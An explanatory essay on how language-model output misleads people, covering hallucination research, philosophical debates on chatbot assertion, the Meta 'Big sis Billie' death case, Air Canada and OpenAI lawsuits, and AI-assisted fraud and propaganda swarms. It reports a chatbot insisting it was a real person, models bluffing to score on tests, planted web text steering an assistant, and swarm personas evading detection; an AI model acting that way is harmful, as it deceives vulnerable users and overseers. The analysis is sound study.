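# How People Are Misled Through Language Models: Misread Answers, AI-Assisted Fraud and Manipulation

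## The two routes by which people are misled

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Companies use these models to build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people ask the chatbots about matters such as their health, money and legal troubles. Generated text leads some readers to false beliefs by two routes. In misreading, a user takes the text as sincere, informed testimony although nobody has vouched for it. In third-party deception, a person or organisation uses an AI system to mislead someone else. The two routes call for different remedies, and a single event can involve both.

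### How a model produces an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software turns those scores into probabilities. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a stop marker or the text reaches a length limit.

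A language model that writes one token at a time may still plan ahead. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced the internal calculations of one of its models as it wrote a rhyming couplet. They found candidate rhyme words already active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the internal representation of "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

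The loop that writes a language model's answer produces true and false sentences by the same calculation, with no built-in step that checks them against the facts. Some chatbots search the web first, which adds better material to the text the loop works from, but the same loop then writes the answer.

Some of the false ones are close to unavoidable in the first stage of training, when developers fit the model to a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. A stranger's birthday follows none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. They then proved a lower bound on such errors by tying generation to an easier task, sorting sentences into valid and invalid. Half the sentences to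 sort are true and half are randomly chosen errors, and the model "accepts" a sentence if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The bound is

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated text that is wrong, err_sort is the share of sentences the model missorts, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong sentences, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the training text. They argue that δ is small after this first stage. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero, and a model that can't tell the right date from the others will missort many sentences. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

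Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to the way tests are scored. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. A model tuned to do well on those tests will answer "30 September" when it only has grounds to say "sometime in autumn". Anthropic found part of the mechanism in Claude. A circuit that leads to "I don't have enough information" is on by default, and a feature that responds to familiar names switches it off. If a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person, the feature can still switch the circuit off, and the model then invents an answer. When the researchers forced the feature on for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model quite consistently said that he plays chess.

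A chatbot's confident tone is generated by the same process as the content of its answers, and asking how sure it is only generates more text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) explains that the training text shows how people express confidence, not how often they turn out to be right. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats it as established that models tend to write "is" where the evidence supports only "might" or "I don't know".

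Language models contain information about their own uncertainty, and researchers can extract it as well-calibrated confidence scores, meaning that about 75% of the answers with a score of 75% are correct. But good calibration does not identify which answers are wrong, according to Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A system that gave every answer a score of 60% and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the errors. In a simulation they matched to published results, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones, a loss developers are often unwilling to accept. Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge instead, with each hedge reflecting the uncertainty behind that particular answer. They think current models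 do this badly and could do it much better, which makes the uniform tone of their answers at least partly a result of how developers train them.

### Errors, lies and manipulation

A statement can be false without being a lie. The words we use to distinguish the two come from dealings between people, so the examples below use a railway clerk.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Presenting a statement as true and taking responsibility for its truth | A clerk tells a passenger that the last train leaves at 10.15. |
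| Sincerity | Saying only what one believes | The clerk believes that it does. |
| Testimony | An assertion that others rely on as a source of knowledge | The passenger has not seen the timetable and plans her evening on the clerk's word. |
| Error | A false statement that the speaker believes | The timetable changed that morning and the clerk has not heard. |
| Lie | A statement the speaker believes to be false, normally made so that the hearer will believe it | The clerk knows the train has gone and sells her a ticket for it, saying it is late. |
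| Deception | Causing a false belief on purpose, with or without words | The clerk sets the station clock back. |
| Persuasion | Changing beliefs or choices by communication, honest or not | The clerk compares the fares and talks her out of a taxi. |
| Manipulation | Influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, often with a hidden aim | The clerk, who earns commission on first-class tickets, plays on her fear of travelling alone. |

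Two of these are awkward to apply to a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as claiming that something is the case. *The definition of assertion* (Marsili, 2024) also requires the speaker to become committed to the truth of a proposition by explicitly presenting it as true. A chatbot's answer has the outward form of such a presentation, but it is much less clear whether anyone has made the commitment.

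Lying raises a similar difficulty. On the most common definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a liar must believe the statement to be false, so the misinformed clerk is not a liar. The standard account also requires an intention to deceive, though *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers reject this requirement. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, review the dispute over whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. On some accounts, models have the right kind of connection to the world to have beliefs about it, while on others they learn only patterns in the form of language.

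Researchers often avoid the dispute by defining deception more broadly. Jones and Bergen count any manipulation that induces a false belief, intended or not, which they concede is broader than ordinary usage. They reserve "strategic deception" for systems that can produce true output but produce false output when instructions or rewards favour it. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, borrow the term "banal deception" for cases where the machine has no motive and the false belief arises from the setting and the reader's habits, especially the habit of believing what one hears until something seems wrong. They add that designers can arrange the setting to exploit those habits. The narrower, everyday sense of deception is more useful for sorting real cases, because using it means asking who, if anyone, wanted the reader to hold the false belief.

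### Who intends the false belief

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. He exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, drawing on the chat transcript and interviews with the family.

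The transcript is about a thousand words long and begins with Wongbandue typing the letter T. He addressed the chatbot, Billie, as a sister and never asked for romantic role play. Its replies were flirtatious from early on, professed feelings for him and proposed a meeting. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The reply began "I'm REAL". When he asked where Billie lived, the chatbot gave a New York street address and a door code. On the evening of 25 March he set off for the train with a roller bag, though his wife and daughter had tried to talk him out of it. He fell near a car park at Rutgers University, injured his head and neck, and died on 28 March after three days on life support.

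Nothing in this account suggests that anyone at Meta wanted Wongbandue to believe a woman was waiting for him. "I'm REAL" is a likely next line in a flirtatious conversation where one party begs for reassurance, and a model can generate it without any motive. The case is therefore one of misreading, but Meta was not blameless. It was the deployer, meaning the company that puts a model in front of users and sets its instructions, and it had created this persona itself, whereas users create most of the bots on its platforms. Its internal rules for chatbots, more than 200 pages long, did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet. A notice at the top of the chat stated that AI generates the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, close to a blue check mark that Meta uses to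 signal an authentic profile.

Nobody seems to have set out to make Wongbandue believe the bot was a real person, but Meta's rules allowed it to happen. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that Meta's personas were still claiming to be real and suggesting dates, so the exchange was not a one-off. Wongbandue's daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the bot had not claimed to be real. Nobody can test that, but he did repeatedly ask the bot whether it was real. Because he was impaired, his reaction is also weak evidence of how most users would have reacted.

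Suppose instead that a worker in a scam operation had been playing Billie. The victim asks whether Billie is real, and the worker pastes the message into a chatbot, asks for a tender reply and sends the victim whatever it writes. The words could be identical to the ones Wongbandue read, but the worker knows they are false and wants the victim to believe them. The message is therefore the worker's lie, even though the chatbot wrote it. A more accurate chatbot would not protect the victim, who never chose to consult one and may never learn that one was involved. Jones and Bergen class such cases as misuse, giving phishing emails as an example, and separate them from harms that arise without ill intent by the user, such as when a system has learned to produce plausible statements instead of truthful ones.

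The two routes combine when a user trusts an answer that an outsider has shaped. For example, someone asks an assistant where to put their savings, and the assistant draws on a web page where a fraudster has planted text. The assistant answers in its usual even tone, and the user misreads the recommendation as disinterested advice. The deployer may know about neither the planted text nor the misreading. Commercial interests could also shape answers in this way. Jones and Bergen raise the prospect of chatbots funded by advertising, with control over their biases sold to the highest bidder.

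### From false text to harm

People arguing about the size of the problem often confuse four quantities: how much false text language models produce, how much of it people see, how much they believe, and how much they act on in ways that harm someone.

The birthday bound and most benchmark scores concern the production of wrong answers. Some benchmarks use deliberately obscure questions, such as which US station first showed a particular Canadian reality series (an example Yona and colleagues cite), so their error rates are a poor guide to the share of everyday answers that are wrong.

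Meta's internal documents contain an example of the second quantity, though it isn't specific to AI. The company estimated that its platforms show users 15 billion likely scam advertisements a day, according to Reuters reporting reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. This figure counts showings, and one person may scroll past dozens of the advertisements without believing any.

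People who believe a falsehood are harder to count, because they do not know they have been misled. Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States, of whom 52% said they sometimes received deceptive answers, 41% rarely and 7% very frequently. The survey included only people who had already encountered such answers, so it cannot show what share of all users are affected. It also misses the falsehoods that respondents still believe, because they could report only answers they had eventually recognized as deceptive.

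The harm a false belief causes depends on what the belief is about. A wrong birthday for a computer scientist does most readers no harm, but a made-up address led a confused man to go out after dark. Even if error rates halve, the number of false answers doubles if people ask four times as many questions. Users may also believe a larger share of those false answers if they respond to better accuracy by checking less.

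These questions of number rest on a disagreement about what happens in each route. Some hold that nobody vouches for a chatbot's answer, so a user who takes it as testimony has mistaken what kind of thing it is. Others hold that somebody is responsible for the answer, at the very least the deployer, so users are entitled to rely on it. On third-party deception, some expect AI to change the nature of fraud and manipulation, because a single operator can hold long, individually tailored conversations with many targets at little cost. Sceptics reply that AI is a new tool for existing practices and adds little to what skilled human swindlers and persuaders could already do.

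## Whether a chatbot's answer is anyone's word

People credited computers with understanding long before language models existed. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that held typed conversations by returning parts of the user's sentences. It scanned each sentence for keywords, and each keyword had templates. One template for "you" matched any sentence containing "you" and, later on, "me". The program kept the words in between and attached them to a stock opening, so "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you". Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner with a good ear who has caught only a couple of words and wants to appear interested. When the program found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or brought up something the user had typed earlier.

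Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Right or wrong, that assumption makes the patient feel understood. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and some were very hard to convince that it was not a person. This worried Weizenbaum because people were increasingly basing important decisions on computer output, and a reader who wrongly sees understanding in a text may go on to see judgment in it. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, he spent the rest of his life reminding people that machines that appeared to talk were never really listening.

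His argument also applies to language models. A passenger who trusts a railway clerk is trusting someone who has read the timetable and would be in trouble for getting it wrong. A chatbot user may be trusting a similar person who doesn't exist. Today's models write far better than ELIZA did, which makes the imagined person more convincing.

Weizenbaum also conceded that ELIZA's rule for answering "Everybody hates me" with "Can you think of anyone in particular" rests on the hypothesis that someone who complains about everybody usually has a specific person in mind. This helps the other side, because whoever wrote the script supplied that hypothesis, so even ELIZA's users were getting a little of that person's view of the world.

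### Indifference to truth

Critics of chatbots take their best-known vocabulary from Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, which is about people. In his account, a liar must think he knows the truth to steer others away from it. A bullshitter says what suits his purpose without caring whether it is true, and hides this by appearing to report how things are. Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is objectionable because of how it was made. He considers bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying, since the liar at least keeps track of the facts.

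In 2024 three philosophers applied this to ChatGPT, in an account that Wyatt, another philosopher, calls influential. They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it can't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from training that aims to produce text resembling a person's, and true sentences appear only where they happen to be likely. Either way, it produces its answers, including the correct ones, without concern for the truth. The three call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and they suggest that the product's design may qualify, because it makes a program look like a conversational partner with beliefs to share. They reject the usual word for false answers, "hallucinations", because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

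Lacking any intention to convey truths is not enough to make something a bullshitter, since a rock lacks it too. The defence of calling ChatGPT a bullshitter is that, unlike a rock, it produces text that its makers designed to look like speech. But looking like speech may not be enough either. On common accounts, a speaker says something only if she means to, which is why a cloud shaped like an arrow does not give directions. If ChatGPT doesn't mean to say anything, then on these accounts it says nothing, and so it cannot say anything carelessly.

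Critics can repair the argument by asking whether the system checks its answer to a factual question against anything before showing it, instead of asking about the system's attitudes. If it doesn't, the charge holds whatever one thinks about machine minds. If the system looks the matter up or runs a calculation, and the result constrains what it writes, the charge fails for that answer. I find this version the most useful because it makes the dispute about engineering rather than minds.

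Wyatt would go further and judge bullshit by the quality of the output alone, building on a criticism by Gunkel and Coghlan. That makes bullshit easier to measure, but a lucky guess would then pass as well as a checked answer, and the comparison with counterfeits was meant to capture the difference between them.

### Characters, make-believe and banal deception

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. This lets people use ordinary words such as "deceives" about the character without attributing human traits to the model. Their simple version has one character, while their more careful version has the model keep many possible characters in play, which the conversation gradually narrows down. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start, but a model that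 reveals its object at the end generates one that fits its earlier answers, and may well name a different one if the user asks for the reply again.

Repeating a question also helps show whether a false answer was invented or learned in training. Invented answers will vary widely from one attempt to the next. A common error learned in training will mostly be repeated, and the character giving it is, in a sense, wrong in good faith. By this test, DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai look invented. A model can also give false answers because the prompt calls for it to play a liar.

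An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage misleads nobody, because the audience knows it is watching a play. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose may not know that the answer is role play. Role play is a good description of how the chatbot produces the answer, but it doesn't determine what the user was entitled to think.

The philosopher Fintan Mallory proposed in 2023 that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning, because nobody meant anything by them, and that users make believe that they do. People can still learn from this make-believe, much as they learn from a scientific instrument, so his account explains how meaningless output could be so useful. It fits less well with users who aren't knowingly pretending, such as Wongbandue, who kept asking Billie whether it was real.

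The media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" better describes such users. Zhan and colleagues adopt the term and contrast it with full deception, which requires a deceiver who can represent what the target believes. Banal deception relies on people's habit of believing what they hear and their tendency to treat a thing that converses as if it were a person. A chatbot that adapts its wording to each user strengthens that tendency. Because designers choose much of the setting, users are less to blame on this account than if they were simply expected to know better.

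The drawback is a very broad idea of deception. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, the most commonly reported kinds of "deceptive" answer were over-simplified ones (54%) and outdated ones (42%). By that standard, many school textbooks would also count as deceptive.

### The company's word

A railway is answerable for the sentences on its platform displays even if no employee believes them. Philosophers discuss such cases as assertion by proxy. When a press secretary reads out a minister's statement, the minister has made the assertion, even if the secretary doubts it, because the minister gave the secretary the job of speaking for her. A company that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers has arguably given the chatbot the same job. If assertion requires someone to be committed to the truth of a statement, as Marsili holds, the company can make that commitment even though the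 software cannot.

The minister approved her statement, whereas nobody at the company has seen the chatbot's. But companies also answer for human staff who put things in their own words. With both staff and chatbots, the company authorises a role. This explanation fits an airline's chatbot talking about the airline's fares better than it fits a general-purpose chatbot that will discuss medieval law or a user's rash, because it is hard to believe that the general-purpose chatbot's developer has agreed to stand behind statements on every subject.

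The best-known legal case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is of the easier kind. It was a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, travellers who had already flown could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about 1,630 Canadian dollars in total and applied for the reduced fare within the week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

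Moffatt's complaint amounted to negligent misrepresentation. That requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading representation, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The tribunal found that an airline owes its customers such a duty. Air Canada offered three main defences:

| Air Canada's argument | Why the tribunal rejected it |
|---|---|
| It was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. | The airline gave no reason for this. In effect it was treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website. |
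| Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. | The airline did not explain why that page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. |
| The terms of its tariff protected it. | The airline described the terms but never submitted them. |

The tribunal awarded 650.88 dollars in damages, and 812.02 with interest and fees.

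It did so without deciding whether a chatbot can assert anything. The airline had made a representation by running a website, and it made no difference whether the words came from a static page or a chatbot. The decision does not establish that the chatbot was a language model, because Air Canada provided no information about how it worked, so it is a weaker precedent for generated text than people often suppose. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) presents the decision as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a lawyers' mailing list, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. A better-prepared airline might have come closer to winning, at least on the contract, but I doubt it would have succeeded in arguing that its own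 website was a separate party.

Companies sometimes defend a chatbot's output rather than disown it. When a Florida mother sued Character Technologies over the death of her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, the company argued that the output was protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that stage, that it was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left open the question of whether it was.

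*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard that could also apply to general-purpose systems. It would require AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard does not depend on what the system believed or intended, much as the tribunal asked only whether the airline had taken reasonable care. It would also rise as systems improve, so an error that was excusable in 2021 might be negligent now. Applying it requires institutions that test systems before and after release and rule on what is true. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. This is a greater concern for politically contested questions, such as the origins of a war, than for routine ones, such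 as an airline's baggage allowance.

### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

A model that has only learned to continue text can fairly be called indifferent to truth. Developers now train models further to give correct answers and express uncertainty, so whether that description still applies depends on what the further training rewards.

Suppose a model takes a test with 100 questions. It has learned the answers to 60 of them and gets those right. On each of the other 40, its best guess has a one-in-four chance of being correct, so guessing should add 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

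| What the model does with the 40 | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, 1 point off per error | Score, 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits doubt | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |

If errors carry no penalty, the model that makes up 30 answers wins by 10 points. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing scores best under such marking, however unsure the model is. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine give no credit for admitting doubt. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

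They propose that each test state a confidence threshold, t, in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The last two columns of the table correspond to thresholds of 50% and 75%. Some exams for people have used penalties of this sort, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want them in the main tests on which developers compete, because a separate test for made-up answers will not change much while every other test rewards guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, since a guess still pays whenever the search turns up nothing useful.

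Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each error took off one point, the older model would score −51 and the newer one −4.

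Human ratings have a similar effect. Developers often have people compare answers and then train the model towards the ones they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters also favour answers that agree with them. It also reports a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof rules out a model that is always right, but not one that declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be useless.

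I don't think "indifferent to truth" fairly describes current models as a whole. Their training rewards correct answers, so it does respond to the truth. But when a model doesn't know the answer, marking that doesn't penalize wrong answers rewards the guess most likely to pass more than an honest blank. Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable when people have to talk about things they don't know. Developers have put their models in that position, so they can also take them out of it. His description now fits particular answers much better than it fits whole models, and a user can't tell which answers from the wording.

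### What a disclaimer takes back

A speaker can weaken an assertion as she makes it. A station clerk who says "I think the last train is at 10.15, but check" commits herself to less than one who says "The last train is at 10.15". Frankfurt describes a social version of this, the bull session, where friends try out opinions on religion or sex and everyone understands that nobody is committed to what they say. He argues that these sessions are not bullshit, because nobody pretends to be committed. If every chatbot user understood its answers in the same way, a false answer would mislead no one, and a short notice that AI can make mistakes might be enough to create that understanding.

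I doubt that a notice saying a chatbot may make mistakes turns its answers into idle talk. If a sign above a ticket window read "Staff may make mistakes," passengers would still plan their evenings around the clerk's answers, because the window is there to answer questions about trains. A blanket notice also applies equally to true and false answers, so it doesn't help the reader decide which to check. A hedge attached to a particular sentence does help, if it reflects real doubt. A company that advertises its chatbot as a source of information but disclaims everything it produces is asking to benefit from people's trust without accepting the obligations that come with it.

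Courts have given some weight to warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT, summarizing a lawsuit for a journalist, falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be inaccurate and soon established that the summary was wrong, the court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as a statement of fact. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence and had suffered no damages.

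This is compatible with *Moffatt*. Moffatt had good reason to believe the chatbot, did believe it and lost money, while the journalist did not believe the summary and Walters lost nothing. The closest Air Canada came to a disclaimer was a link to the correct rule, and the tribunal didn't think customers had to follow the link. Together, the two cases suggest that a warning protects a company to the extent that it changes what a sensible reader would conclude. Neither shows what would happen if someone with no means of checking saw the usual small-print notice, believed a general-purpose chatbot anyway and came to harm. Experiments can measure how many readers notice or heed such warnings.

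### Whether a model could be honest

The arguments so far assume that the model itself has no beliefs to express sincerely, but some researchers disagree. They point out that models contain information about their own uncertainty, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models can also assess their own answers. If a model has an internal state that tracks whether a sentence is true, that state resembles a belief. The model would then be honest in some sense when it writes what the state supports, and close to lying when it writes the opposite.

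The usual reply is that even a simple device can track something without having beliefs about it, as a fuel gauge tracks the petrol in a tank. Defenders answer that a gauge does only one thing, whereas a belief combines with other beliefs and shapes many kinds of behaviour. Experiments can partly establish how far the internal states of language models do that, but there is no settled philosophical view of how far they would need to do it to count as beliefs.

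Role play raises another difficulty. The same model can play a doctor or a flat-earther, so an internal state may reflect what the current character would believe. To count as the model's own belief, a state would have to stay the same when the character changes.

A third reply is that beliefs are not enough, even if a model has them, because trust in testimony depends partly on what happens to people who get things wrong. Kalai and colleagues remark that students are rewarded for bluffing in exams but learn outside school that it is worth admitting doubt. A model can't lose a customer or be sued. Its developer can retrain it, which is a kind of consequence, but the developer decides whether to do so. Even an honest model might therefore need someone to be accountable for its answers.

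I find that last reply convincing, and it limits how much we would settle by resolving the dispute about belief. Developers can make progress without resolving it by training models to hedge when their internal signals indicate doubt, as Yona and colleagues propose.

### Who should change

If generated text is nobody's testimony, the obvious remedy is for readers to treat a chatbot's answer like an anonymous tip, as a reason to look further. This would be demanding, and checking everything would remove much of the reason for asking. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, 54% of people kept using ChatGPT after receiving answers they considered deceptive, 39% cut back and 7% stopped. Continuing can be reasonable if most answers are good, but the result suggests that bad experiences alone won't stop people from misreading answers.

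Those who emphasise role play or banal deception look for remedies in product design. A product could drop the human name and the claims to have feelings, and keep the notice that it is a machine visible throughout the conversation. The case for belief-like states supports training the model so that its wording matches its internal uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues think this change has to start with the people who write the tests and run the leaderboards, because a developer who trains a cautious model now will see it fall in the rankings.

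If the company that deploys a chatbot answers for its text, that company should improve the chatbot, confine it to subjects it handles well, or pay for its mistakes. Air Canada knew its own refund rules and could easily have checked the chatbot against them, while Moffatt had no particular reason to suspect a problem. The public seems to lean this way. When Zhan and colleagues asked people who was responsible for misleading answers, half named the designers, 10% named the users, and 21% blamed ChatGPT itself. Blaming ChatGPT is close to the position Air Canada took, which the tribunal found remarkable.

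A reader can be wrong to imagine a sincere speaker behind a chatbot's answer and still be right to hold the company to it, as with the platform display. I think this is the best reading of cases like *Moffatt*, where the company knows the subject and invites questions about it. General-purpose chatbots are a harder case, because no developer can check answers on every subject in advance. A duty of reasonable care would still require some things of the developer, such as not training the model to bluff.

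## Whether AI changes fraud and manipulation or only their tools

A person who uses a chatbot to deceive someone is clearly responsible for the lie, but people disagree about how much the chatbot adds. Swindlers and propagandists worked without chatbots for centuries, so the answer depends on what limited them. One view is that labour did, because each target took hours of a skilled and fluent person's time. The other is that lies were always easy to produce, and the hard part was getting people to notice and trust them, or getting the money out afterwards.

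### The case that labour was the limit

In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks building an intimate relationship with the victim by text, then steers them into a false investment. The scammer has to write convincingly in the victim's language, be available at odd hours and remember everything already said, which limits how many victims one person can handle. A language model can write the messages at any hour, and ordinary software can store each conversation and give it to the model before each reply, so one operator could run far more conversations at once.

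Fake identities have become cheap too. *GenAI against humanity* (Ferrara, 2024) describes a website that sold pictures of non-existent people for $2.99 each, or $1,000 for a thousand. In March 2019, fraudsters used a synthetic copy of a German chief executive's voice to trick the head of a British subsidiary out of $243,000. A human mimic might have made the same call, but the fraudsters would have had to find one. Ferrara attributes the wider access to these techniques to cheaper computing power, open-source tools and interfaces that non-specialists can use.

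The Ash Center's *Weaponized AI*, from Harvard, describes scams as "now fully automated", with AI agents writing millions of messages tailored to individual victims. The FBI is more cautious. Its report on internet crime in 2025 was the first in 25 years to include a section on AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* (2026), the bureau wrote that synthetic content is becoming harder to detect and easier to make, so criminals can "potentially" use it for successful fraud. This describes how the tools are improving but doesn't establish how much more money criminals make with them.

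People's circumstances may also matter more than the speed of scammers' methods. "Scam GPT", a report that the security researcher Schneier (2025) highlighted in *Use of Generative AI in Scams*, describes scammers as changing and speeding up their methods. It also stresses that scams exploit social vulnerabilities, such as insecure work or being away from home, and that technical fixes alone won't remove these.

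### AI swarms

Propaganda also takes labour, because somebody has to write the posts, keep up the fake identities and answer the people who respond. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, that AI agents could take over this work. These agents are programs that use a model to pursue a goal over many steps. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt in real time to people and platforms, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

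Such a swarm might begin by mapping who talks to whom on a social network and picking a receptive community. Its personas would join in, using the community's slang and posting at irregular times to help evade older detection systems, which look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. They would then try many versions of a message and spread whichever got the best response. Unlike an election advertisement, the personas could stay for months or years.

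The aim would be to fake a consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think. Someone who sees forty apparently unconnected people agree will tend to count forty opinions, even though one operator is behind them all. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of pooled judgments to beat experts, depends on those judgments being independent.

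Schroeder and colleagues' main comparison is with Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose staff ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this shows how cost and slow iteration hold back an operation run by people, though they add that the agency also wanted to sow distrust and so may not have failed entirely. A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because the agency had state backing and produced plenty of content, but most people never saw it.

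Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly where platforms reward engagement over authenticity, and they think a move to smaller communities and verified news outlets might reduce them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), an October paper on Mali and Ethiopia, still describes swarms as "a plausible near-future escalation". Concern about swarms therefore rests on what agents can do, and there is no record yet of a swarm changing a country's politics.

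### The case that false content was never scarce

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that demand, not supply, limits misinformation. Producing more of it changes what people read only if some of them wanted more falsehoods than they could find. But misinformation was already plentiful and free. Much of it went unnoticed, and AI doesn't give people more time to read. The average internet user consumed very little, while a small and very active group sought out most of it.

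They also doubt that better-made falsehoods would matter much. Photoshop has let people fake convincing images for decades, and AI can improve honest journalism as well. Because people see far more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance. A message tailored to one person also still has to reach them, and generative AI does not make delivery cheaper. Their supporting point that language models held no direct information about users has weakened since 2023, because a model connected to the right tools can now search a target's social media profiles.

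The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined whether the 2024 elections bore out fears about AI deception. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they reviewed all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of political AI use. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a cloned one. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

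The best-known case was a phone message that used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to urge people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a voice impersonator could have recorded it about as easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million, far more than the recording cost to make.

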